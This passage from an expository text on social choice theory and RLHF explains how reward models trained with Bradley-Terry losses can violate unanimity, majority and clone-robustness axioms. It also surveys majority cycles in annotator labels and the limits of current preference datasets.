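All these rates depend on where the profiles come from, and nobody knows the right source for a new application. Smoothed analysis avoids the need to choose a single source. Computer scientists developed it to explain why some algorithms run quickly in practice but very slowly in the worst case. An adversary picks the worst input, and random noise then alters it slightly. If the problem usually disappears after this change, it depended on an unlikely coincidence in the input.

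Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, applied this idea to voting. Xia argues that worst-case analysis may suit rare, high-stakes elections but not the frequent, low-stakes group decisions that AI systems increasingly support. In Xia's model, the adversary gives each of n voters a probability distribution over rankings, chosen from a permitted set, and each voter independently draws a ranking from it. The smoothed likelihood that rule r satisfies a property X is

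the minimum, over all permitted choices π₁, …, πₙ, of Pr(X holds for r on P),

where P is the profile that results when voter i draws from πᵢ.

In Xia's model, an adversary chooses each voter's distribution over rankings from a permitted set. Xia proves that the worst-case probability of a majority cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows if no mixture of the permitted distributions contains a cycle, even one that includes ties. Otherwise, the worst-case probability does not vanish. For example, suppose a third of the voters start with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and each voter has a 10% chance of switching to a random ranking. The expected majority margins fall only from 33% to 30% of the electorate, so the cycle becomes more likely as the electorate grows.

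Other conflicts do disappear as the number of voters grows. If one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, no rule can treat voters equally, treat alternatives equally and still choose one winner. With two alternatives, this conflict arises only when there is an exact tie. If an even number n of voters choose at random, the chance of a tie is about 0.8/√n, which is 8% for 100 voters and 0.8% for 10,000. Xia shows that the corresponding conflict for three or more alternatives also disappears, and proposes a tie-breaking method that makes it disappear much faster.

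*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) starts from any profile and randomly disturbs each voter's ranking. For every rule studied that violates Condorcet consistency, independence or the requirement to elect a majority's first choice, this noise did not make the violations unlikely. It did make violations of monotonicity, participation (the absence of no-show paradoxes) and strategy-proofness unlikely, even for groups of voters, as long as the groups were small enough relative to the electorate.

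Rules violate Condorcet consistency and monotonicity at different rates because of where the violations lie in the space of profiles. Each profile can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each ranking. Violations of Condorcet consistency fill whole regions of this space, so a small change to a profile deep inside one does not move it out. Violations of monotonicity lie close to the boundaries where the winner changes, and noise rarely leaves a large electorate that close to a tie. Plassmann and Tideman's simulations show the same difference between the two axioms.

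The five-person colour example lies inside such a region. If each person's ranking in a large population with the same proportions is replaced by a random one with probability δ, every expected margin is multiplied by 1 − δ, and so are both sides of the Borda inequality. For any δ below 1, Borda will still almost certainly choose red over the majority's blue. The violation therefore does not depend on the example's exact proportions, but estimating how often real populations fall inside the region requires data on their preferences.

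Flanigan and colleagues also find that noise resolves Arrow's impossibility, but only because of a technicality in how Arrow defined a dictator. They leave open whether a slightly stronger version survives.

Even where noise helps, it may require an enormous number of voters. Earlier guarantees assumed that noise could turn any ranking into any other with a reasonable probability. Under the more realistic Mallows model, the probability of a new ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs of alternatives that have changed order and φ is between 0 and 1. With ten alternatives and φ = 0.5, a complete reversal is about 35 trillion times less likely than no change. Flanigan and colleagues prove that plurality and Borda need only a moderate number of voters for noise to remove ties and opportunities for manipulation. For maximin and anti-plurality, the number of voters needed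 can grow exponentially with the number of alternatives.

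## Proofs that reward models can break unanimity and majority axioms

The rules compared so far can return any ranking of the alternatives, but a trained reward model usually cannot, because it uses one shared set of parameters to score every response, including those no annotator has seen. If each response's score were fitted separately, the Bradley-Terry fit would rank responses in the same order as the Borda count and so respect every unanimous preference, but sharing parameters can remove that guarantee.

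### Responses as points and voters as directions

Ge and colleagues study this restriction in a model they call linear social choice. Each response is a point x in a space of d dimensions. Its coordinates are features of the text, such as the embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents it. A reward model is a vector θ in the same space, and a response's score is the inner product

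r(x) = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d·x_d.

Responses further along the direction of θ score higher, so the ranking depends only on that direction. Each voter also has a vector, which determines their ranking in the same way. An aggregation rule takes the voters' rankings and returns a single vector.

A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer applies this formula to the embedding. But training normally adjusts the embedding too, whereas linear social choice holds it fixed.

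Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, illustrate the restriction with three responses at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward either rises or falls along the line, so it can produce only two of the six rankings, and neither puts the middle response first. When the responses are points in a plane, the reward vectors that score a given pair equally form a line. Ten responses give 45 such lines, which divide the plane of reward vectors into at most 90 sectors, each with one ranking. Linear rewards can therefore produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

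Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward in d dimensions can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses, provided the points have no special alignment. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a linear reward can usually rank a handful of responses to one prompt in any order. The restriction to linear rewards still matters because the same vector has to rank the responses to every other prompt.

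### The theorem of Ge and colleagues

Suppose a rule chooses θ to minimize a total loss that adds ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) for each voter who prefers a to b. Ge and colleagues prove that every such rule violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency on some profile if ℓ is convex, never decreases and takes some value below ℓ(0). The Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + eᵗ), meets these conditions. In this setting, pairwise majority consistency requires a rule to produce the majority ranking only when some θ can produce it.

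The proof starts with three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters rank them a, b, c, and the rest rank them in reverse. By symmetry, the Bradley-Terry scores are equally spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The only vector that produces these scores is (0.47, 0), which gives the second coordinate no weight.

The proof then adds a near-copy of each response, close enough to the original that the fitted vector hardly changes. For some tiny ε, the copy of c is at (−ε, 2ε), and the copies of a and b are ε to the left of the originals. The majority has the vector (1, 1) and the minority has (−1, 0), which produce the rankings above. Both vectors give c a score of 0 and its copy a score of ε, so every voter prefers the copy. But the fitted vector gives the copy a score of about −0.47ε and ranks it below c. This violates unanimity. It also violates pairwise majority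 consistency, because the majority's own vector would have produced the majority ranking.

The original proof puts the copy at a slightly different point, where the vector (1, 1) would rank it below c. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains an incorrect vector but that the theorem still holds after correction. One way to correct the proof is to move the copy to (−ε, 2ε).

### Why the best fit reverses an agreed preference

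If all the voters agreed and some vector matched their ranking, minimizing the loss would not require getting any comparison wrong. Multiplying that vector by a larger number widens every gap in the right direction and brings the total loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Disagreement among voters limits the length of θ, because large score gaps raise the loss on disputed pairs. For a pair on which voters split two to one, the average loss is lowest, at 0.64, when the scores differ by 0.69. If the gap grows to 5, the average loss rises to 1.67, because the votes of the minority add much more to it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this limit to a finite budget. Comparisons that occur often, or that involve responses far apart in the space, affect the loss most, so they have the most influence on how the fit uses the budget. A unanimous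 preference between two nearby responses has little influence.

An example with one voter and a direct limit on the length of θ isolates the effect. The voter's vector is (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). Their scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the voter ranks them a, c, b. If θ must have length one, the vector with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss is about (0.998, 0.055). The scores are then 0.998 for a, 0 for b and −0.094 for c. The fitted ranking is therefore a, b, c, which places b above c even though the only voter prefers c.

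The table compares the loss at this vector with the loss at the voter's own vector, shortened to length one.

| The voter's preference | Loss at the voter's vector | Loss at the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

Ranking c and b in the wrong order adds 0.07 to the loss, but turning θ towards a reduces the loss on the other two comparisons by 0.40. Every unit vector that ranks c above b has a total loss of at least 1.49.

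If the budget lets θ be longer than about 4.3, the best fit ranks all three responses as the voter does. Even with θ at length one, the fit correctly ranks c above b if the data compare those two more than about 7.3 times as often as each of the other pairs. Whether a reward model respects this voter's preferences therefore depends on how the developer collected the comparisons.

The reversed preference is also weak. The voter scores c only 0.05 above b, compared with 0.5 for a. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 would favour b over c by a factor of only 1.1, although with β = 10 the factor would be 2.6. The theorem of Ge and colleagues relies on an even smaller gap, since its unanimous pair can be arbitrarily close together. It proves that a violation exists, but not that it is large enough to matter to a user.

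### More flexible reward models

Reward models can violate these axioms even when the reward is a curved function of the features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can violate both axioms. They also prove that neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two can violate unanimity, assuming a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. Two features and three voters are enough in both cases.

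In the polynomial proof, two of the three voters want the first feature, x, to be high, and the third wants the second feature, y, to be high. Hollender and Kraiczy arrange the disputed responses so that whenever x rises, y falls by more. The reward −x − y then ranks these responses as the majority does, and they are positioned so that no other polynomial of the allowed degree fits as well. But this reward falls as either feature rises. When two further responses differ slightly, with one higher on both x and y, all three voters prefer that one, but the reward model ranks it lower.

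Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people. Some developers already have people or AI models compare responses against written principles. A violation of unanimity would then mean that the reward model scores a response higher even though it is both less helpful and more harmful than the alternative. This matters more in practice than violations with a large electorate, where voters are hardly ever unanimous.

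For every degree, there is a set of responses on which polynomial reward models of that degree can break unanimity, but no single set does so for every degree. The construction uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For networks, it uses 27 responses at width 2, 1,683 at width 10 and about 1.5 million at width 100. On any fixed set of responses, a flexible enough model can give each response its own score, and unanimity holds. The proofs therefore rule out a general guarantee, but violations could still become rarer as models grow. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

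### Changing the rule or the data

Ge and colleagues first try to repair the rule by using a loss with one term for each pair, which penalizes disagreement with the majority regardless of its size. This restores pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that every linear rule that uses only the majorities violates unanimity on some profile. When no vector can match all the majorities, the rule has to reverse at least one, and it may reverse a unanimous one because it treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 100%. Developers also discard the size of the majority when they reduce each split of opinion to a single majority label.

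Restricting rewards to linear functions can also cause rules that normally respect unanimity to violate it. The Kemeny rule respects unanimity when it can return any ranking, but not when it must choose the best ranking that a linear reward function can produce.

Ge and colleagues do find a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it goes through the remaining responses in order of their Copeland scores and takes the first that some vector can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. The guarantee holds only if every voter's ranking comes from a linear reward. Otherwise, there may be no vector that respects all the unanimous preferences, and Nasipuri and colleagues note that the rule then returns nothing. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not test the rule against existing training methods.

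Hollender and Kraiczy change the comparison data instead of the loss. A linear voter's preference between two responses depends on the difference between them, which has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, provided that voters are linear and at least two of them have different directions. The proof covers a wide class of convex losses, and unanimity then holds for every pair of points in the space, including pairs that nobody compared.

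For the Bradley-Terry loss, a short calculation shows why. If a voter prefers one response to another and the fitted gap between them is s, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−s)) = ½·[log(1 + e^s) + log(1 + e^(−s))] − s/2.

The part in brackets is the same for s and −s, so when comparisons cover all directions evenly, its total depends only on the length of θ. For each voter, the total of the −s/2 terms is proportional to −θ·v, where v is the voter's vector scaled to length one. The loss summed over voters is therefore lowest when θ points in the direction of the average of these scaled vectors. Unanimity holds because if every voter gives a difference a positive score, the average does too.

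The average of the voters' vectors can rank two responses differently from the majority. Suppose 60% of voters have the vector (1, 0) and 40% have (0, 1), so θ points along (0.6, 0.4). Now take two responses whose difference is (1, −2). The majority prefers the first by 1 and the minority prefers the second by 2. The fitted score of the difference is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the reward model ranks the second response higher. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency fails in this ideal setting for a broad class of losses, but they doubt that the axiom is desirable here. It would require the reward to follow (1, 0) alone when that group has 51% of the votes and (0, 1) alone when it has 49%, and a compromise seems better.

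The data requirement is hard to meet. Even if the directions are evenly spread, unanimity can still fail when the lengths vary in the pattern of an ellipse. A developer can rescale the lengths during training, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

### Reversed preferences in fitted rewards

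Nasipuri and colleagues measured violation rates on real rankings from 2,710 elections, in each of which five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under deliberation. In each trial they drew 500 elections, represented the 2,000 statements by a standard text embedding with 768 dimensions, and fitted one linear reward to all the rankings.

They compared the Bradley-Terry fit with their own method, which penalizes each majority preference the vector violates. The table shows how many pairs each fit ranked opposite to the voters.

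| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Fit that penalizes reversals | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The Bradley-Terry fit reversed about one unanimous preference in 45. A fit with a free score for each statement would reverse none, so these reversals come from the shared vector and any imprecision in the fitting. Unanimity was common enough to make the rate meaningful. The reported averages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, while only one in sixteen would be expected if five people ranked at random.

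The 22.71% is harder to interpret because it may come partly from the shared vector and partly from the difference between Borda and majority rule, and the study does not separate the two. The rate also depends on having several opinions about each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency if every comparison has a single label.

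The second row of the table shows that a much better fit was possible with the same embedding. But Nasipuri and colleagues count reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting, and a vector with 768 adjustable numbers can closely match about 3,000 pairs without generalizing to new statements. The result therefore shows that Bradley-Terry reverses preferences that could have been preserved, but it is not evidence that the alternative would rank unseen responses better.

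Another experiment suggests that reward models can preserve a strong shared preference even when users disagree a lot about something else. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on preferences about simulated movement tasks. In one task, all users wanted to avoid forbidden regions but disagreed about speed, and the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still gave safe movements higher values than unsafe ones, although it rewarded the majority's preferred speed too much. The budget explanation would predict this result if safe and unsafe movements differ clearly and are often compared in the data.

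Violations of unanimity have therefore been measured only for a linear reward on a fixed embedding. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations are possible for polynomials and neural networks, but do not measure how often they occur. None of these studies counts how many unanimous preferences are reversed by a large language model trained as a reward model, where training on the comparisons also changes the embedding.

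### Near-duplicate responses

Uneven data can also change a reward model that can give each response any score. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt independence of clones to this setting in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Their axiom, robustness to approximate clones, requires that adding a response very similar to an existing one barely change the existing scores, and that the two similar responses get nearly the same score. The axiom assumes enough data to know, for every pair of responses, the true share of people who prefer one to the other.

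They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit violates the axiom, using an example with three groups of annotators that make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Annotators prefer response a to b 64% of the time, b to c 64% of the time, and c to a 55% of the time, which gives a the highest Borda count. If the developer adds an exact copy of c, b has the highest count instead, because annotators prefer b to c more often than they prefer a to c, and that comparison now counts twice. The table gives the approximate Bradley-Terry scores, with the average set to zero.

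| Response | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| b | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| c | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Copy of c | | −0.09 |

The reward model now scores b above a, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but near-copies are harder because any similarity cut-off merges some pairs of responses and leaves other pairs separate that are almost as similar.

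Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each response by the share of the whole response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then weight each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. In one example, the response space is a square, and responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) gives the copy and the original a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. They prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if annotators value similar responses similarly. In the three-group example, splitting c's weight between c and its copy restores the original scores exactly.

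The correction requires a measure of similarity and a definition of the whole response space, and for text there is no obvious right choice of either. Two responses that differ by the word "not" may be close in an embedding but opposite in meaning. The weights also give rare kinds of response more influence, which helps if they are rare because of chance in sampling but may not help if they are rare because they are useless.

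To test the method with trained networks, Procaccia and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They built one dataset with near-duplicate descriptions and one without, and trained a neural network on embeddings of the descriptions. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward without the duplicates and art the highest with them. Under the weighted fit, each topic's reward was roughly the same on both datasets. So the failure can occur in trained networks, but the test used only one prompt, simulated annotators, and duplicates that the researchers added on purpose. They say it does not show how common the problem is.

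Near-duplicates are likely in real data. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer to each prompt, so sampling produces many versions of the same answer that differ in wording or length. The number of versions of each answer that annotators see depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people want.

Near-duplicates can cause a violation only when annotators disagree in a way that no single set of scores can represent. If one set of scores reproduces every preference share exactly, it minimizes the loss no matter how often each comparison occurs, so duplicates change nothing. There must also be enough duplicates. In the three-group example, b overtakes a only when responses like c make up more than 42% of the sample, and without the copy they make up a third.

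Lack of robustness to clones is therefore a real weakness in the standard fit, but the axiom does not yet predict how often a reward model's ranking will change. A developer could measure this by removing or reweighting near-duplicates in an existing dataset, retraining the reward model and counting how many pairs of other responses change order. Some pairs will change order by chance, so the developer would need to compare this count with the count from ordinary retraining on the original data.

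## Cycles and single labels in human feedback data

Near-duplicates are one consequence of letting a language model supply the alternatives. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists several other ways RLHF differs from an election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the alternatives are all possible prompts and responses, and annotators see only a small sample. Each annotator compares a few pairs, few annotators see any given pair, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the model. A reward model also has to score responses that did not exist when the annotators did their work, whereas a voting rule chooses only among the candidates on the ballot.

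Dai and Fleisig restate some axioms to fit this setting. Their version of unanimity covers unseen responses and voters. If everyone in the population prefers a to b by more than a margin ε, a's reward must exceed b's by more than ε. The margin excludes violations like the one in Ge and colleagues' theorem, where the two responses can be arbitrarily close.

Their version of Condorcet consistency is a bigger change. It requires the reward model to favour a over b when voters prefer a on average, weighted by strength of preference. If 60% of voters prefer a by one point and 40% prefer b by two, the average favours b, so a reward model can satisfy this axiom while overruling the majority. The original axiom still makes sense for any finite set of responses, and how often it applies depends on how often majority preferences contain cycles.

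### When a reward function can match the majority

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that if no pair is tied, some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when there is no majority cycle. A cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a would require r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. If there is no cycle, some response must be undefeated. Otherwise, one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it until a response repeated, which would complete a cycle. Giving the undefeated response the highest score and then repeating the process with the remaining responses produces the reward function.

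Checking every set of three is enough to detect a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c, then a, c and d form a cycle. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

The theorem is about which preferences a reward function can represent, but Bradley-Terry fitting may not find the right function even when one exists. The colour example has no majority cycle, but its fitted scores put red above blue. A cycle can also be harmless. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses beat each other in a cycle with majorities of 51% to 54%, and a fourth response beats all three with 51% to 53%. No reward function matches all six majorities, but the fourth response has the highest Borda count, so a Bradley-Terry fit still ranks it first.

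### Cycles in small panels and in populations

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They first assume impartial culture with at least three labelers. A simple bound for three labelers shows why cycles become so likely. If n responses are split into separate groups of three, each group independently has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none of them does is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 43% with 30 responses, 85% with 100 and 99.7% with 300.

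Liu and colleagues then extend the result to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight λ. A labeler draws a response for first place with probability proportional to its weight, then draws second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. As long as all the weights stay between two fixed bounds, the chance of no cycle still falls exponentially with the number of responses. They conclude that a reward model will very probably fail to capture human preferences.

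That conclusion holds for the panel of labelers but not for the population they come from. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers a to b with probability λ(a) / (λ(a) + λ(b)). This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight λ as the score. The population therefore has no majority cycles, and a reward model can represent its preferences perfectly. Cycles appear in the panel because a small panel's majority on a close question can easily differ from the population's. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles disappear as the panel grows.

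In simulations, Liu and colleagues gave one response up to 1.65 times the weight of every other. At that weight, 62% of the population prefers it to any given rival, so it is the population's Condorcet winner. But as the number of responses n grows, the chance that a panel of three labelers has any Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, because each added response is another that two of the three might prefer.

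The three labelers' cycles are real conflicts if the system serves only those three people, but mostly noise if the labelers are a sample of its users. In the second case, it is right for a reward model to smooth the cycles out. When there is no Condorcet winner, Nash learning spreads probability over several responses. Liu and colleagues consider this an advantage because they see it as a way to preserve minority preferences. In their own random model, however, the spread reflects who happened to be on the panel.

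The Luce model also lacks the features that cause or prevent cycles in real populations. Everyone draws from the same distribution, so no groups have systematically different values, and the model has nothing like the left-right dimension that makes cycles rare in elections. Liu and colleagues also drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle, a rate they describe as "not small". The rate among parties and candidates in national election surveys was 0.06%, a hundred times lower.

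Feedback on AI could resemble either case. If the responses to a prompt differ mainly in how cautious they are, annotators' preferences may be single-peaked, which would rule out cycles even with a thousand responses. If the responses differ in several ways that groups of annotators weigh differently, each added response makes a cycle more likely.

*REBEL* (2024), which proposes a reinforcement learning method, cites the high level of disagreement among annotators as a sign that such cycles are common. But annotators can disagree without producing a cycle. If 60% of them hold one ranking and 40% hold its exact reverse, the majority on every pair agrees with the first ranking, so there is no cycle.

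### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF works well in practice, even though it can violate the majority axioms, because developers rarely pay two people to label the same comparison. They prove that if every pair of responses has exactly one label, the fitted reward satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

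The proof follows the derivation of the Borda count, which showed that the fitted scores rank responses by their observed wins. With one label per pair, a response's observed wins are the number of others it beat, so the fitted scores rank responses by the Copeland rule. A response that beats all the others therefore ranks first, and if the labels form a ranking, the scores give the same ranking. As before, a small penalty on large scores keeps an undefeated response's score finite.

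When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend the majority labels described earlier, which also lead to the Copeland rule. This version also satisfies unanimity if every labeler has a complete ranking. Suppose everyone prefers a to b. Whenever a majority prefers b to some response c, the same people prefer a to c, so a beats everything that b beats. Since a also beats b, it has more wins than b.

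Unanimity can fail when each pair has only one label. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each has one win and all three get the same score, even though every label comparing a and b favours a. This is a weak objection, because only one person labelled that pair.

Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's compliance with the majority axioms "largely incidental", since it results from the cost of labels, but they also offer it as an explanation of why RLHF works. They do not test whether satisfying these axioms improves a model. Agreement among evaluators is a simpler explanation. Halpern and colleagues observe that RLHF methods have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and most reasonable rules give the same result when people agree.

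### Whose majority the labels reflect

The majority in the theorem is the majority of the labels, which can easily differ from the majority of the population. In a large population with the same proportions as the five people in the colour example, 60% prefer blue to red, 60% prefer blue to green, and everyone prefers red to green, so blue is the Condorcet winner. Suppose a developer labels each of the three pairs and fits a separate score for each colour.

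| Source of the labels | Blue first | Red first | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different random person for each pair | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| The majority of three random people for each pair | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| One random person for all three pairs | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| The majority of the whole population | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When a different person labels each pair, the fit always satisfies Condorcet consistency, but it ranks the population's Condorcet winner first in only 36% of cases, less often than it ranks red first. In the 24% of cases with a tie, the three labels form a cycle that does not exist in the population.

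In practice, one person may label all the pairs for a prompt. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of labelers who ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. For such a prompt, the reward satisfies the majority axioms because it copies the ranking of the only voter, who is a dictator in Arrow's terms.

When many different people label the pairs, the majority axioms rarely require anything. Suppose 75% of the population agrees with a common ranking on each pair. For four responses, six independent labels form some ranking about half the time, and they match the common ranking 18% of the time. For nine responses, the 36 labels form a ranking less than once in a thousand times. Pairwise majority consistency applies only when the labels form a ranking, so it is then almost always satisfied trivially.

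The theorem also assumes that each response has its own score, which isn't true of a reward model meant to generalize. Suppose there are a thousand prompts, each with a red-type, a blue-type and a green-type answer, and one label for each pair. A reward model that scores answers by type can't fit every label, because labels on different prompts conflict. Minimizing the total loss over all the prompts is the same as fitting the shares of labels, which are about 40% for red over blue, 60% for blue over green and 100% for red over green. The best fit is therefore the Borda ranking again, with red first. A network that memorized each label would follow the Copeland rule on every prompt, but what it learned would not apply to new prompts.

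Majority labels can put blue back in first place if enough people label each pair. Suppose the majority label correctly favours blue over red with probability q, and blue over green with the same probability. Over many prompts, blue averages 2q wins per prompt and red averages 2 − q, so blue comes first only if q is above two thirds. With three labelers per pair, q is 0.648 and red still wins, but five labelers raise q to 0.683 and blue wins. If the population preferred blue by 51% to 49% instead, the developer would need about 460 labelers per pair for blue to win.

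### Pairs that nobody compares

Xiao and colleagues assume that every pair of responses has a label. Labeling every pair is feasible for four responses, which form six pairs, but 100 responses to one prompt form 4,950. They acknowledge that some public datasets compare only two responses per prompt. In those datasets, the majority axioms apply only to that pair and do not cover other responses the model might give.

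When some pairs are never compared, a response's number of wins depends partly on how often it was compared. Suppose a wins its only comparison, against b, while c wins all three of its comparisons, against d, e and f. If each response has its own score and the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores, the fitted scores are about 1.07 for a and 1.99 for c. The fit ranks c above a even if everyone in the population would prefer a to c, because no label compares them. Xiao and colleagues mention an earlier counterexample by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, which also violates pairwise majority consistency by varying the number of comparisons from pair to pair.

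In a trained reward model, the order of a and c would depend mostly on how their texts resemble others in the data. Halpern and colleagues describe how the model has to generalize from the labelled responses and chosen prompts to new ones, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population. A theorem about fully labelled pairs does not cover any of these generalizations.

### Richer representations and the cost of disagreement

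How a reward model represents responses determines which ones it can score differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the model's error into a part due to the representation and a part due to aggregation. Let p be the true share of people who prefer one response to another. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same in the embedding, and let σ(Δr) be the share that the reward model predicts from the difference in scores. The excess loss, meaning the loss beyond the minimum that perfect knowledge of p would give, is

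average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr)),

where KL measures how far the second probability is from the first. The first term, the embedding loss, is the information lost when the embedding cannot tell responses apart. The second, the agreement cost, arises when no single set of scores can reproduce the shares that remain.

The paper illustrates this with three responses that beat each other in a cycle, each by two thirds to one third. An embedding that merges the first and third responses hides the cycle, because the averaged win rates all become one half. The agreement cost is then zero, but the embedding loss is about 0.057 per pair. An embedding that separates all three responses has no embedding loss, but scores can't reproduce a cycle. Equal scores fit the cycle best, and they give an agreement cost of about 0.057 per pair, so the total error is the same for both embeddings.

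Adding new distinctions to the representation while keeping all the old ones cannot raise the embedding loss. The theorem also proves that a lower bound on the agreement cost rises with the richness of the embedding. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that the cost itself rises, and the paper acknowledges that the actual frequency of cycles may not rise.

Enrichment can even remove cycles. Suppose everyone ranks nine responses in the same order, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and a crude embedding sorts them into the groups {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. A random member of the first group beats a random member of the second with probability 5/9. The second group beats the third with the same probability, and the third beats the first. The groups form a cycle even though everyone agrees on the ranking. An embedding that separates the nine responses lowers both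 terms.

The paper also reports experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers. As the embedding gained dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If a richer embedding keeps all the old distinctions and the scores are unrestricted, the reward model can still give the same score to responses that the smaller embedding merged, so its best possible loss on the same population is no higher. An increase in the total must therefore come from something other than the preferences alone, such as incomplete fitting, groupings that lose some of the old distinctions, or the theorem's limits on scores. In ordinary training, a richer model may also overfit a small dataset, but that could happen even if everyone agreed.

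A positive agreement cost does not imply a majority cycle either. The colour example has no cycle, but no set of scores reproduces its shares.

### Measured cycles and disagreement

No study appears to have measured how often majority preferences form cycles in human feedback on language model responses. The main public datasets make this hard to measure. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them with its own dataset, Community Alignment.

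| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (Anthropic) | 169,352 | 115 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

HH and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so they contain no majorities and no direct measure of disagreement about the same responses. Pooling single labels from different people would not solve the problem. If 75% of people agree with a common ranking on each pair, independent single labels form a cycle in 19% of all sets of three responses, even though the population's majority preferences contain no cycles.

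Community Alignment is more promising because at least ten people judged the same responses to each of those 2,582 prompts. But each annotator chose only the best of four responses, and such choices cannot reveal a cycle. A developer can turn each choice into three comparisons, with the chosen response beating each of the others. Only people who chose a or b then contribute a comparison between them, so a beats b exactly when more people chose a than b. The majorities therefore always form a ranking, however the annotators would rank the responses they did not choose.

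The question annotators are asked also affects which voting rule a reward model's loss function implements. If 40% of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A and 25% rank them C > A > B, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the Borda count ranks B first. If annotators instead choose only their favourite, and each choice counts as a win over the other two responses, A beats B by 40 to 35 and B beats C by 35 to 25. A Bradley-Terry model fits these data perfectly when each response's score is the logarithm of its number of first choices, so it ranks A first. The loss function therefore implements plurality on favourite-only data, while it implements Borda on full comparisons and Copeland on majority labels.

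The responses annotators see limit what they can disagree about. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the values people preferred in a response, but responses from 21 language models covered little of it. When they sampled sets of four responses to a prompt in the usual way, an average of only 15% of sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. A low rate of disagreement or cycles in an ordinary feedback dataset could therefore occur just because the responses were too similar.

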